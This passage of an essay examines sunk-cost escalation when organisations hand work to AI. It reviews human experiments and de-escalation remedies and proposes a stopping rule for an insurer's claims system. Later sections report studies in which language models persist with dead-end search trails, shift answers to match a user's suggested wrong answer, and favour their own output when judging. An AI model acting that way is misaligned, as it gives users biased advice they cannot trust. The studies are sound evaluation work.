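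Shi and colleagues also ran two shorter experiments that make self-justification an unlikely explanation. Participants chose whether to discuss an emotional experience with a human stranger or an AI, and the researchers then randomly assigned them to one or the other for five minutes. Afterwards, 70.1 per cent of those who had talked to the AI chose AI for a future conversation, compared with 45.5 per cent of those who had talked to a person. The shift appeared even among people who had asked for a human and got the AI. These participants had no choice of AI to justify, and they found it more supportive than they had expected.

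These studies are therefore good evidence that using AI can lead people to want more of it, but weak evidence of escalation. Everyone in the month-long study used AI, so we can't tell how their preferences would have changed without it. Participants reported what they would choose, but the researchers didn't check whom they actually turned to. The final analysis included only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled, and those who dropped out may have liked the daily conversations less.

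### Effort put into the system itself

*I wanted it to feel more personal* (2026) comes closer to adaptation spending. It looked at people who customised AI systems for company and support. Some said they felt some responsibility to maintain, refine or keep using the AI because they had put effort into customising it, which is close to the textbook description of the sunk-cost effect. Others felt that customising had made the AI more relatable or more worth using, so the same effort may also have raised the AI's forward value. The study relies on self-reports and can't separate the sunk-cost effect from this increase in value.

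Some evidence also suggests that handing work to software weakens the influence of past investment. In *Beating Irrationality*, Herrmann, Kundisch and Rahman (2011) analysed about 7,000 auctions on a German website that charged a fee for every bid. Bidders who had already paid more in fees were more likely to make an irrational decision, but this effect was only about half as strong among those who let an automated agent bid for them. Herrmann and colleagues think this is because the agent's users had put in less time, effort and emotion. However, bidders chose whether to use the agent, and calmer people may be more likely to use one.

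If their explanation is right, the considerable effort of relabelling eighteen months of files could make staff reluctant to give up an AI system. Once it's running, though, they may put so little effort into each claim that they would give it up without much regret. A test would then focus on the people who did the setup.

There is little evidence that past investment leads people to give something a bigger role rather than just keep it. Some may come from research on the American professional basketball league, cited by Herrmann and colleagues. Teams in the league take turns choosing new players, so using an early pick means giving up something valuable. Players picked ten places earlier got about 200 more minutes over a season than their performance would predict. A coach deciding on minutes has already seen the player perform, much as an office deciding whether to hand more work to an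 AI system has already seen the system work. But a player picked early may also have promise that the statistics don't show, in which case the extra minutes would be justified.

### An experiment that would settle more

No known experiment randomly varies how much people have invested in an AI system, shows them its errors, and then lets them decide how much to rely on it, though one may exist. None of the studies above does this, but Biswas and colleagues provide much of the method.

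Participants could act as managers of a small claims office, paid by results. A random half would spend 20 minutes labelling old claims to set up an AI system. The others would spend 20 minutes labelling documents for an unrelated project, for the same pay, and then receive the system already set up. Both groups would read the same sample claims, so that neither knew more about the work. The researchers would script the system's answers beforehand and tell everyone that both versions were equally accurate, because people who had set up their own might otherwise reasonably expect it to be better.

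In a trial of 12 claims, the system would get 11 right for half of each group and 8 right for the other half. Participants would first estimate its accuracy, which would show whether the setup work had inflated their forecasts. The researchers would then tell them the true figure and offer three choices for the next 40 claims: let the system settle them alone, keep a human handler checking its proposals, or return the work to the handler.

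The payoffs need to be close, because a bias as small as the 12 cents in the digit-counting experiment would not show up if one option paid twice as much as another. The researchers could adjust the handler's fee and the penalty for errors so that, after the bad trial, returning the work would be worth $2.00, checking $1.95 and full delegation $1.90. The order would reverse after the good trial. Participants would see the fees and penalties but not these totals.

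These invented results after a bad trial show how the choices would separate reluctance to give up a system from willingness to give it more authority:

| Group | Delegate more | Keep checking | Return the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received the system ready to use | 15% | 35% | 50% |
| Did the setup, and only became reluctant to withdraw | 15% | 50% | 35% |
| Did the setup, and became keener to hand over more | 30% | 35% | 35% |

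If setup work had the same effect after good and bad trials, that would be a sunk-cost effect with no special reaction to failure. If it had a larger effect after bad trials, people would be defending their effort in the face of poor results. To test whether the pressure to keep using the system grows with each step, the researchers could repeat the choice over several rounds and randomly assign new setup work before each one. Everyone would have to continue to the next round whatever they had chosen, because otherwise only people who favored the system would remain.

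The experiment would have to be large. If about half of the people given a ready-to-use system kept it in some form, researchers would need roughly 100 people who did the setup and 100 who didn't to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 0.5. For an effect of 0.1, they would need about 2,500 in each group. Comparing the effect after good and bad trials would require four groups, each about twice as large. With only a few hundred participants, a finding of no effect would be weak evidence against the small effects that the better recent experiments have found.

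Effort may also be the wrong thing to vary. Herrmann and colleagues list experiments in which people who had worked harder to choose an option were more likely to stick with it after a clearly better one appeared. But they also list a failed replication and a study arguing that time doesn't produce a sunk-cost effect at all. A second version should therefore charge participants a randomly chosen setup fee, so that they can't take a higher price as a sign of a better system. Neither version could reproduce eighteen months of work or a promise made to a board.

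To test this, researchers would need real companies whose costs changed by chance, as in Guenzel's study of takeovers. Exchange rates could change the cost of AI systems in this way. If a British company agrees to a one-off setup fee in dollars and the pound falls before it pays, the system costs more in pounds but works no better. Researchers could then check whether companies that were unlucky with the exchange rate kept their systems longer after bad audits, or gave them more to do. They would have to leave out companies that also pay their running costs in dollars, since a weaker pound would make those systems more expensive to keep.

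## Setting the conditions for stopping in advance

An organisation can guard against letting past spending sway its decisions about AI, even if it doesn't know how strong the effect is. Before it hands more work to AI, it can decide what result would make it stop, while nobody yet has a failure to explain. Researchers have tested this remedy and more than a dozen others, mostly in role-playing experiments. Some remedies worked once but failed when other researchers repeated the test, and some worked in one experiment but did little for senior executives in another.

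### Judging people on how they decide

In *Deescalation Strategies*, the best-known comparison of remedies, Simonson and Staw (1992) gave people bad news about an investment and tried six techniques for making them respond to it. People invested less new money if they expected others to judge how well they had made the decision, if the researchers made failure less threatening, or if they first wrote down minimum targets below which the policy would change. Pala, Vriens and Vennix, in *Effects of causal loop diagrams on escalating commitment*, report that listing the advantages and disadvantages of every option did not help. People who expected others to judge them on the results of their first investment invested more.

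Judging people on how they decide is meant to let them stop without losing face. The claims director at the American insurer can then earn credit for reading the audit, working out the cost of all three options and then returning the work to the handlers. If she has to answer for the AI system's results instead, only a turnaround can save her reputation.

The finding has not replicated. In *Effects of process and outcome accountability on escalating commitment* (2021), Schulz-Hardt and colleagues set out to study how the two kinds of accountability interact. They kept their materials and procedure as close to the original as they could and found neither effect. They then ran a second experiment with more participants and stronger accountability, and again found neither effect. *Deescalation strategies*, an entry in FORRT's replication atlas, lists this as the only attempt to repeat the study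 and records it as failed.

A company may still want to judge managers on how they decide, since the results of a single handover depend partly on luck. But it shouldn't rely on this to prevent escalation, and it has little reason to fear that judging managers on results will make them stick with a failing system.

The 2021 experiments tested only accountability, so they don't show whether minimum targets or milder consequences for failure would help. The insurer's chief executive could tell the claims director beforehand that ending the trial won't count against her. This would take almost no effort, but the support for it comes from one study whose other main finding failed to replicate. Dunegan and colleagues tested a related idea in a working organisation and did not find that lowering a project's risk of failure reduced escalation.

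### Letting somebody else decide

Another common recommendation is that whoever made the first decision shouldn't make the next one. Staw's 1976 experiment already tested this, because half his students inherited the first choice, and Schultze and Schulz-Hardt (2022), in *Does change of responsibility reduce escalating commitment?*, replicated it with this remedy in mind. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* reports a preregistered rerun with 400 people recruited online, which suggests how much difference a new decider might make. After bad results, people who had chosen a division themselves gave it an average of $8.41 million of the next $20 million, and people who had inherited the choice gave it an average of $6.99 million, an effect size of about 0.3.

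But the gap was wider after good results, when people gave $11.49 million to a successful division they had chosen and $9.02 million to one they had inherited, an effect size of about 0.5. The new deciders gave less to the earlier choice whether it was failing or succeeding, so replacing the decider could also make an organisation lose some AI projects that work.

The same problem appears in experiments with real money. In *Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions*, Doerflinger, Martiny-Huenger and Gollwitzer (2023) had people play a simplified poker game against a computer, in which they paid to reveal one card at a time and could quit at any time. In half of the 100 rounds of the first experiment, the computer made the early bets. The 51 players were more likely to carry on after bets they had made themselves, and in two later experiments this held after the researchers controlled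 for whether players liked the initial bet. Players who weren't responsible for the earlier bets were more likely to quit hands they should have played. Even so, responsibility made decisions worse, because players continued more readily after their own bets than after bets an algorithm had chosen as the best available.

Stopping rules set in advance seem to help executives too. In *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain* (1997), senior executives decided whether to withdraw a failing new product. Of five decision aids, bringing in a new person to make the stop decision reduced commitment the most, slightly more than a stopping rule set in advance by someone else. Neither removed the bias completely.

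Staw, Barsade and Koput (1997), in *Escalation at the credit window*, followed 132 Californian banks for nine years. When senior managers left, banks set aside more money for loan losses and wrote off more bad loans. Loan losses did not predict departures, which makes it less likely that the bad loans had driven the managers out. New managers seem to have admitted losses their predecessors had been unwilling to face.

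A later study, *Effects of CEO Turnover in Banks* (Sarkar, Subramanian and Tantri, 2019), casts some doubt on this reading. It examined 79 changes of chief executive at Indian government-owned banks, where chief executives have to retire at 60 however well the bank is doing. New chief executives raised provisions for bad loans, relative to income, by 8.5 per cent in their first quarter, and lending fell by about 7 per cent during the year of the change. The extra provisions did anticipate loans that later went bad, but the fall in lending did not come from cutting off borrowers whom the previous chief executive had kept afloat with new loans. The banks' shares also fell by 1.7 per cent over the three days around the new chief executive's first results, although investors usually welcome honest disclosure of bad loans.

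Sarkar and colleagues conclude that the new chief executives were protecting themselves from blame for decisions they hadn't made and didn't yet understand. A new claims director could do the same with a sound AI system, because she would be blamed for any scandal while her predecessor would get the credit for any success.

A change of manager can also come too late. Chulkov and Barron use data on more than 3,000 American firms to argue that some chief executives keep funding failing investments to hide their mistakes, then leave before the results become public. An insurer that waits for its claims director to move on may learn of a failure only after she has gone. It would be safer to set a decision date that falls before she expects to leave.

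The successor's relationship with the first decider may also matter. In the first experiment in *Vicarious entrapment*, 55 students learned that a stranger had invested in a division that then did badly. Those who had imagined his thoughts and feelings gave the division more of the next $10 million than those who had tried to stay objective, with an effect size of 0.58. In another experiment, with 54 students, those who had imagined a day from a hiring manager's perspective gave his disappointing recruit more generous pay rises and holidays, with an effect size of 0.59. In the last experiment, 33 economics students wrote about a time they had worked either with others or alone. Those who wrote about working with others invested 0.96 standard deviations more in a stranger's failing choice, and felt worse about themselves after seeing the stranger's bad result.

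Those samples are very small, and an effect of almost one standard deviation from a short writing exercise is hard to believe. But the precaution is easy to take. If the insurer has two suitable people, it should pick the one who hasn't worked closely with the claims director. It should also avoid a strong supporter of AI, given what Schulz-Hardt and colleagues found about preferences.

Changing who decides whether to continue a project has another drawback, which appears at the start of the project. The American Accounting Association describes an experiment on subordinates who forecast costs for their superiors. If a different superior will decide on later funding, subordinates may have less to gain from a reputation for accurate forecasts, and so may understate costs in the first proposal. The new superior may then make better decisions about later funding, but for projects that should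 never have been approved.

Keeping the original decision-maker seems better when that person saw the project from the outset as a real option, meaning an investment made in stages with a right to expand, continue or stop as news comes in. In *Do We Really Need to Change the Decision Maker?* (Boulding, Guha and Staelin, 2017), people who saw a project this way took bad news at a key event more seriously than newcomers did, and they escalated less. If the insurer's first proposal had included a plan to count the errors in April and then choose whether to expand or withdraw, the claims director might have been the right person to make that choice. Her proposal included no such plan, so the case for an outsider is stronger.

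### Giving the deciders better information

Stating opportunity costs means telling people what else their money and staff could achieve. Pala and colleagues cite a 1986 study by Northcraft and Neale, among others, in which people invested less once they knew of alternatives. But in *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain*, drawing executives' attention to opportunity costs, or to uncertainty and possible bad outcomes, had little effect because they distorted the information to make the product launch look more successful than it was. A manager who wants to carry on with the AI system could similarly find reasons to doubt the insurer's figure for returning the work to handlers.

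Pala and colleagues tested whether a more structured picture of the problem would help. Students played a director of a supermarket chain who had backed a discounting strategy. They first invested about €760,000 on average, and then learned that the strategy was doing badly. Some then received a list of factors the company should monitor, some received a diagram of how those factors affected one another, and others received neither. They next invested the following amounts on average:

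| Help received | Students | Second investment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38 | €624,000 |
| List of factors | 47 | €489,000 |
| Diagram | 31 | €433,000 |

Students given the diagram invested less than students given no help, but not reliably less than students given the plain list, and it was uncertain whether the list reduced investment compared with no help. Even the students without help invested less than before, so they weren't escalating in the strong sense of adding more after failure. A company could reasonably give its decision-makers a one-page list of what causes the system's errors, without commissioning anything elaborate.

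Pala and colleagues report that experiments have also given only marginal support to appointing a devil's advocate, someone whose job is to argue against the project. That person can at least make sure that objections are raised at the meeting.

In *Promoting De-Escalation of Commitment*, Molden and Hui tried to change people's motives instead of their information. They prompted some participants to think about growth and advancement before making a hypothetical financial decision. In two studies, these participants put less into a poorly performing investment than people who got no prompt or who had thought about safety and security. Molden and Hui argue that people looking for gains notice alternatives and worry less about recovering losses.

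I would be wary of using this with AI.

 

The remedy could backfire here, because people often present handing more work to AI as the growth option and returning it to staff as the timid one. An executive who has just been thinking about advancement might favour the failing system. If the insurer uses the prompt at all, it should ask executives what else the company could build with the same $300,000.

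### Committing to a limit

Simonson and Staw's participants invested less when they set their own minimum targets, but the executives deciding on a new product got little benefit from rules they had written for themselves at launch. Rules someone else had set in advance worked much better. One likely reason is that a good threshold is hard to set in a complicated market. A manager who hopes to continue may also choose a target she is sure to meet. The insurer's claims director should therefore help define what counts as an error but leave the threshold to someone else.

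A budget is a simpler kind of limit, and reaching it is a good time to recalculate, but not enough reason to stop. Heath's 1995 research found that people who set a budget for a project tend to stop when they reach it, even if finishing would pay. Suppose the insurer caps spending on its next handover at $300,000 and expects the handover to bring in $450,000. Once that money is spent, the contractor needs another $40,000 to finish, and the expected benefit hasn't changed. Stopping would save $40,000 but give up an expected $450,000. Sticking to the cap would be right only if the overrun had revealed a bigger problem, such as further overruns to come.

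People can also prepare by making an if-then plan, which ties a response to a situation before it arises. Doerflinger, Martiny-Huenger and Gollwitzer (2017), in *Planning to deliberate thoroughly*, tested one on 83 people using a version of Staw's task. Half wrote "If the situation looks unfavorable, then I will deliberate thoroughly!" three times. Those who had the plan and then got bad news put less into their original choice than people in the other three groups taken together, with an effect size of 0.59.

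Doerflinger and colleagues caution that the plan did not have a reliably different effect after bad news than after good news, so it may have made people readier to change course whatever the news. They then ran two experiments with the poker game, where the cards gave players real odds and mistakes cost them money. Players who planned to deliberate were again less inclined to stay in a losing hand.

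The wording of a plan can change what people do. Doerflinger and colleagues describe an experiment by Henderson, Gollwitzer and Oettingen in which people answered quiz questions using a strategy they had chosen. Those who planned to switch strategy after disappointing feedback did so even when their latest answers had been improving. Others, who planned to think about how the strategy was going, switched only if the recent trend was also bad. Planning to switch leaves less room for excuses, but planning to reflect allows for a genuine recovery. When someone says an AI system is getting better, that may be an excuse or a genuine recovery, so the insurer needs to decide beforehand how much improvement would be enough.

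### How often to review

Frequent reviews may delay the decision to stop a project. *For Project Managers, Fewer Reviews Might Yield Timelier Decisions* (Long, 2018) describes an online game in which people managed a multi-stage project. Players who reviewed the project more often took longer to abandon it. They did respond when its value fell, and they were most likely to give up midway through. Perhaps each review gives a manager another chance to find an encouraging sign, or to put the decision off until the next one.

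In a 1998 experiment by Kirby and Davis, however, increased monitoring reduced escalation. The two findings are compatible if monitoring means being watched by someone else, since the players in Long's game reviewed their own project. The insurer can collect error figures every month but decide whether to continue on only one set date. It should keep a separate emergency power to suspend the system immediately if the system starts harming customers.

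### A written rule for the claims system

In October 2026, the American insurer's audit has found about eight errors in every 100 small claims. The claims director says that a new model will fix this, so the insurer agrees to keep the present arrangement until the end of April 2027, with handlers checking every payment. It writes down now what will happen then:

| Part | What the insurer writes down | What it rests on |
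|---|---|---|
| Measure | The number of errors the system makes on 600 randomly chosen small claims | Judgement |
| Threshold | More than 27 errors (4.5 per cent) sends the work back to handlers | Evidence that an outsider should set it, and the insurer's own forecast for the figure |
| Date | 30 April 2027, with one three-month extension after a near miss | Limited evidence for fewer decision points, and judgement for the length |
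| Person | A named director from another division, with no part in choosing the system | Fair evidence for a new decider, and weak evidence for avoiding close ties |
| Way back | Handlers settle 100 small claims a month without seeing the system's proposals | Judgement |

The finance department can derive the threshold from the forecasts. Suppose the original forecast, which valued the handover at $150,000, assumed two errors per 100 claims. The audit found eight and cut the value by $120,000, so each further error per 100 claims costs $20,000:

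value of handing over = $150,000 − $20,000 × (errors per 100 claims − 2)

Returning the work is worth $100,000. The two options are equal at 4.5 errors per 100 claims, or 27 in 600. The formula assumes that every extra error costs the same. Finance should recalculate the break-even rate if the cost of returning the work changes.

A larger sample makes a bad system less likely to pass. With only 100 claims and a limit of four errors, a system that still got 8 per cent wrong would pass about one time in eleven. With 600 claims and a limit of 27, it would almost never pass. A system close to the threshold could pass or fail, but the wrong decision would cost little. At five errors per 100, for example, handing the work over is worth only $10,000 less than returning it.

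The claims that handlers settle on their own give them practice and give the insurer a way to test the system. By the end of April, handlers will have produced 600 answers. The insurer can then run the latest version of the system on the same claims, so the test will fully reflect any recent improvement. Senior handlers should double-check the answers, since handlers make mistakes too, and the insurer should withhold the answers from the supplier, because a system adjusted to fit them could pass without being any better on new claims. The insurer also has to keep enough experienced handlers to take back all the work, because settling a hundred claims a month will preserve their skills but won't replace people who have left.

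The outside director confirms the count and orders the return if the system fails. She can set the threshold aside only for a new fact that changes the calculation, such as a law that alters what the insurer owes its customers, and she must give her reasons in writing. The chief executive should announce the rule to staff at the start. People tend to trust those who persist, so it may help if stopping in April would mean keeping a promise, though this is a guess.

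### Holding the next model to the date

The claims director said the next model will fix the problem. The rule makes this a testable prediction that, by 30 April, the system will make no more than 27 errors on the 600 claims. She and the outside director should each write down how likely they think this is. Waiting six months costs $20,000 in avoidable errors. The handover would be worth $50,000 more than returning the work, so waiting is worthwhile only if the chance of gaining that advantage is above 40 per cent.

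Suppose they agree on a 60 per cent chance that the errors are of a kind better models can fix, and an 80 per cent chance that the next model will fix them if so. The overall chance is 48 per cent, which just justifies waiting. If the new model arrives and the error rate hardly moves, they should become less confident that the problem is fixable at all:

chance it is fixable after one failure = (0.6 × 0.2) ÷ (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4) = 23 per cent

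The chance that the next model succeeds is then 80 per cent of 23 per cent, or about 18 per cent. Another six months would cost $20,000 for an expected gain of about $9,000, so the insurer should return the work even if the claims director is as hopeful as before.

A fall from eight errors per 100 to five, however, would suggest that better models do help. The insurer can therefore decide in advance to grant the three-month extension if the system makes between 28 and 33 errors. Waiting three months costs $10,000, so the chance of success only has to be above 20 per cent to justify the extension. The insurer grants no further extension after that, and if the supplier has postponed its new model, the insurer tests the existing version.

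## Asking an AI system whether to continue

The American insurer could also ask a language model about its April decision. The model had no part in spending the $900,000 or making promises to the clerks, and its reputation doesn't depend on the claims system. But it may still be biased towards continuing, because the human writing it was trained on includes plenty of people arguing that they have come too far to stop. Researchers have therefore run some of the classic experiments on models to test for this bias.

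### Four versions of Staw's task

Barkett and colleagues gave a version of Staw's two-division task to o4-mini, an OpenAI model from April 2025. In the first 2,000 trials, the model either made the first $10 million investment itself or took over from a predecessor. When it had made the choice itself, the prompt added that its job depended on sound judgement. It then split another $20 million, and the division that had received the first investment got these average amounts:

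| First investment | After good results | After bad results |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own choice | $14.41 million | $4.65 million |
| Inherited from a predecessor | $14.19 million | $5.18 million |

Staw's students gave about $13 million to a failing division they had chosen, nearly three times as much as the model. The model's extra escalation was (4.65 − 14.41) − (5.18 − 14.19) = −0.75, so having made the first choice itself moved it $0.75 million away from escalation. The model may have done well partly because its training data included descriptions of Staw's famous experiment.

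In the next 2,000 trials, the model advised a vice-president who had made the first choice alone. After losses, it supported none of his 500 proposals to reinvest in the same division, but it also supported only 63 of 500 proposals to move the money to the other division. After good results, it supported only 28 of 500 proposals to keep funding the successful division and 429 of 500 to move money away from it. This is the opposite of how it split the money itself, so either it gives strange advice when asked to approve a plan or the scoring is wrong. Its lack of support for reinvesting after losses is therefore weak evidence that it recognises escalation.

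Barkett and colleagues then had two models exchange three rounds of messages before investing, always after their own choice had gone badly. They scored the pair as escalating in 99.2 per cent of trials when the models decided as equals, and in 46.2 per cent when one decided and the other advised. These figures are hard to trust because the paper gives the same numbers, 0.992 and 0.462, for the average share of money going to one division. Those shares would also make the overall average 0.728, but the paper reports 0.487. Until someone repeats it, the experiment is a reason to be careful about letting models debate a decision, but it doesn't establish how much money they would waste.

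In the last 2,000 trials, the model played a finance executive who had championed a failing division for over two decades. The executive's stock options depended on the division, and the prompt also described the executive's job insecurity, divorce and child's college fees. The model put an average of 69 per cent of a new $50 million into the failing division.

This experiment had no control condition, such as one in which the executive had the same troubles but no history with the division. Barkett and colleagues compared the result with an even split, so we can't tell which part of the story mattered. The model may have acted out the character in the prompt, and someone whose stock options depend on a division has a selfish reason to fund it anyway. The answers were also very repetitive, so the 2,000 trials provide much less information than 2,000 people would. The reported quartiles imply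 that at least a quarter of the trials produced exactly 64.61 per cent and at least another quarter exactly 83.60 per cent.

### The same answer with different odds

Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, found no sunk-cost effect in gpt-oss-120B, a larger OpenAI model whose weights anyone can download. Bose asked the model whether to continue projects, with and without a sentence about earlier investment. The prompts also varied in whether they named the experiment, whether they used a textbook project or an invented one, and whether they gave the model an agreeable personality, a sceptical one or none. In all twelve combinations, mentioning the investment changed the share of answers in favour of continuing by less than 2 percentage points, compared with about 35 points in people.

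However, Bose's prompts stated that continuing had poor prospects and that stopping was more cost-effective. When the right answer is this obvious, a moderate bias may not change the AI system's answer.

Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026), in *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, could detect smaller shifts because they tested Jev, a model that picks from a list of options and gives a probability for each. They collected 2,000 answers to an investment question from Arkes and Blumer and an edited version of it. Jev never chose to invest, but prior spending raised the probability it gave to investing from 1 per cent to between 6 and 7 per cent in the original question, and from zero to just over 9 per cent in the edited one.

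Such a shift matters if software acts on the probability. Suppose a company's program closes a project automatically when Jev puts the probability of stopping at 95 per cent or more, and otherwise sends the case to a manager. In the original question, the probability would be 99 per cent if the prompt left out past spending, and the program would close the project. Including past spending would lower the probability to about 93 or 94 per cent, and the project would stay open until a manager looked at it.

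Both questions strongly favoured one answer, so they don't show what would happen in a close case. In the original question, past spending multiplied the odds of investing by between six and eight. If it did the same for a project in which Jev would otherwise have a 30 per cent probability of investing, that probability would rise above 70 per cent and the answer would change. Nobody has shown that the effect carries over in this way, but a model that always answers easy questions correctly could still be unreliable when the decision is close.

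An AI system's correct answer to a famous question is also weak evidence that it will answer an unfamiliar one correctly. Imperatrice and colleagues asked Jev which was more probable, that a person had a certain job or that the person had the job and also belonged to an activist group. Having the job must be at least as probable as having the job and belonging to the group. Jev got the classic version right in all 500 trials and an adapted version wrong in all 500. Earlier studies of sunk costs also disagree. Imperatrice and colleagues cite He and Liu, who found little sensitivity to sunk costs, and Chen and colleagues, who found effects that varied in strength and direction between models and conditions.

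### Models that follow an old trail

An AI agent, a model that can take a series of actions such as searching documents, can also persist with a failing approach. In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) had models answer questions by searching small collections of invented documents. One question was which organisation the curator of a fictional event had founded. Some documents led from the event to the curator and then to the answer, while others led through the organising committee to an unrelated company.

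Before a model started, Xiao and Yu filled its record with 10 searches it had supposedly made. In one version, those searches followed the dead end. In another, they were about as long but concerned unrelated documents. The model then had 12 searches or document readings of its own, and Xiao and Yu counted it as switching if at least one search brought up mostly useful documents.

Without any earlier record, every model switched to the useful trail every time. These are the results with the two kinds of record:

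| Model | Switched after unrelated searches | Fall after dead-end searches |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next | 87% | 63.5 points |
| GLM-5 | 100% | 17.4 points |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 15.0 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 8.0 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 7.5 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 6.7 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 5.0 points |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 100% | 3.6 points |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 100% | None |

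After the dead-end searches, Qwen3-Next switched in 23.5 per cent of cases, down from 100 per cent. The length of the record accounts for 13 points of that drop, and the dead-end content accounts for the other 63.5. Most of the other models also became somewhat less likely to switch, but they still switched in more than 80 per cent of cases.

It's doubtful that this is a sunk-cost effect. The prompt told the model to continue its investigation from where it had left off, and the dead-end record gave it a line of investigation to continue, while the unrelated searches did not. The prompt also didn't mention that this line had failed. In a separate test, Xiao and Yu described the same earlier work as either the model's own or a previous assistant's, and detected no difference in switching for any model. This counts against self-justification as an explanation. If anything, Qwen3-Next switched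 less when the work was described as a previous assistant's.

They also let the models make their own mistakes by rigging the first five searches to favour the dead end. Qwen3-Next switched in 24 of the 25 trials in which it went on to make an unrigged search. But it stopped before that point in the other 175 trials, so this result doesn't cancel out the first one.

Whatever the cause, the finding matters to anyone who asks for advice at the end of a long conversation. If the insurer's staff have spent weeks asking a model to repair the claims system, the conversation is full of attempted repairs, and the model may suggest another. They should ask in a new conversation and give the model a short list of facts.

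### How to put the question

The insurer should leave out what it has spent, how long it has worked on the system and who chose it. It should keep the facts that affect the future, including the error rates so far, the costs still to come, the money left in the budget and the cost of returning the work to handlers.

The case for leaving past spending out of the prompt is stronger than for leaving out who made the choice, since who made it had little effect on its own in either Barkett and colleagues' first experiment or Xiao and Yu's. Leaving out who made the choice is still sensible, because that has no bearing on the future and could encourage the model to answer as a loyal sponsor would.

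Stating a preferred answer seems more dangerous. In another experiment, Xiao and Yu added a sentence in which the user suggested a wrong answer, said they were unsure and asked the model to check. This reduced accuracy by 15 to 44 percentage points in six of the nine models they could analyse, and had no detectable effect on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 or Opus 5. So the claims director shouldn't write "I think we should give it another six months, but please check."

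Telling a model to ignore sunk costs is a poor substitute for deleting them from the prompt, because a model can't give weight to a figure it never receives. In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that instructions meant to reduce bias made three older models slightly less accurate on a group of four judgement biases, including sunk costs. They pooled the results for all four, so the instructions might still help with sunk costs in particular.

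The insurer can then test whether the omitted facts would have mattered. Its rule already determines what to do at each error rate, so the model would be more useful for estimating the chance that the system will pass the April test. The first version of the question might read:

> A system makes about 8 errors per 100 insurance claims. On the same test claims, the last two upgrades reduced its error rate from 11 to 9 per 100, then from 9 to 8. The supplier plans one more upgrade before 30 April. What is the probability that the system will then make no more than 27 errors on 600 claims?

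A second version would add that the insurer has spent $900,000 on the system, and a third would add that the person asking chose it. Staff should ask each version about 20 times, in a new conversation each time, because a model can give different answers to the same question. Suppose the estimated chance of success averages 35 per cent with the first version and 45 per cent with the second, and the gap is clearly larger than random variation would explain. Waiting for the new model is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 40 per cent, so mentioning the past spending would have changed the decision, and the insurer should use the 35 per cent estimate.

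This comparison between two offices with the same future and different pasts is much easier to make with a model than with a committee. The claims director can't forget the $900,000 before answering again, but a new conversation with the model starts without it. If the answer is the same with and without the past spending, that shows the spending didn't affect the estimate, but the estimate could still be wrong.

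If the insurer asks the model to choose between options, the insurer should ask again with the options in reverse order. In a question about reducing risks, Jev chose the option that prevented more harm in 99.6 per cent of trials when that option was listed second, but in only 65.6 per cent when it was listed first.

The type of model may matter too. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) compared 20 models on risky choices and found that reasoning models were insensitive to the order of the options and to whether the question was framed as gains or losses, while conversational models were sensitive to both. This favors using a reasoning model, though the study tested gambles, not sunk costs. A more advanced model isn't necessarily safer. *Behavioral Economics of AI*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, reports that larger and more advanced models often give rational answers to questions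 about beliefs but become more human-like on questions about preferences. This is another reason to ask the model for a forecast and leave the choice to the insurer's rule.

If the insurer consults several models, it should query them separately and compare their answers before showing any model another's answer. At least one model should come from a company that doesn't supply the claims system, since Imperatrice and colleagues cite evidence that models favour their own output when judging.

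Good judgement about when to stop may still not improve the results. *Good Judgment, Bad Advice* (2026) tested decision models as supervisors of AI agents, with options such as continuing, recovering from a failed approach or abandoning the task. The supervision raised costs without making the agents more successful. The insurer should therefore record the model's estimate as one more forecast, beside those of the claims director and the outside director, and base its decision on the count of errors on 30 April.

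## Withdrawing from a failing system

Suppose the American insurer's system makes 39 errors on the 600 test claims on 30 April 2027. That is well over the limit of 27 and too many for the three-month extension, so the work has to go back to the handlers. The insurer must do this while the supplier asks for another chance, the clerks wonder why they spent a year relabelling files, and the chief executive remembers what he told investors. Experiments are little help here, because participants can withdraw just by writing down a smaller number. Researchers have instead studied how large organisations got out of projects that had gone badly wrong.

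### The baggage system at Denver

Denver began building a new airport in September 1989 and planned to open it in October 1993. In August 1990, a consultant's study warned the city that there probably wasn't time to build and test an automated baggage system for such a large airport. The city decided to open with the usual system, in which workers tow luggage carts with small tractors. In *Denver International Airport*, testimony to Congress from its auditors at the General Accounting Office, Gryszkowiec (1995) reports that United Airlines wanted automation on its own concourse so that bags would reach connecting flights quickly. After United agreed to a 30-year lease in June 1991, the city chose an automated system for the whole airport. Of the study's five options, this was the most likely to miss the opening date.

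The contractor, BAE Automated Systems, was to move bags from check-in to the aircraft within 20 minutes. GAO's *New Denver Airport* (1994) gives the contract price as $193 million and describes 4,000 carts running on more than 17 miles of track at up to 24 miles an hour.

Unfinished construction delayed the airport's opening until March 1994, and after that, only the baggage system delayed it. That April, the city invited reporters to watch a test with 7,000 bags. They saw piles of clothes under the tracks, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Cutting Your Losses*. After a jam in tests, the system lost track of which carts were full and loaded more bags onto them. Mayor Wellington Webb postponed the opening indefinitely but still said the airport wouldn't open until he had seen the baggage system work.

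Webb changed his mind that summer. The city was paying for a nearly finished airport that it couldn't use, and the Los Angeles Times' *Denver Airport to Bypass Balky Baggage Mover* put the cost of delay at $33 million a month. Logplan, a German consulting firm, recommended building a conventional baggage system as well. BAE promised to have the automated one ready by 9 October, but Webb didn't believe this date was any more reliable than the earlier ones.

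The conventional system would cost about $51 million. GAO projected that the city's airports would lose $18.75 million a month, after income from the old airport, until the new one opened. At that rate, the conventional system would pay for itself if it brought the opening forward by just under three months. It couldn't be ready until early 1995, so most of the money would be wasted if BAE met its October date, but some engineers thought the automated system might need another two years. The break-even estimate excludes labour, and United expected to need about 600 more baggage workers.

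Denver's airport opened on 28 February 1995, 16 months late. Tugs and carts served all three concourses. The automated baggage system ran only on United's concourse, where it carried ordinary bags to departing flights and large items, such as skis, from arriving flights. *The Baggage System at Denver* describes this as making the system "work" by drastically reducing its complexity and performance.

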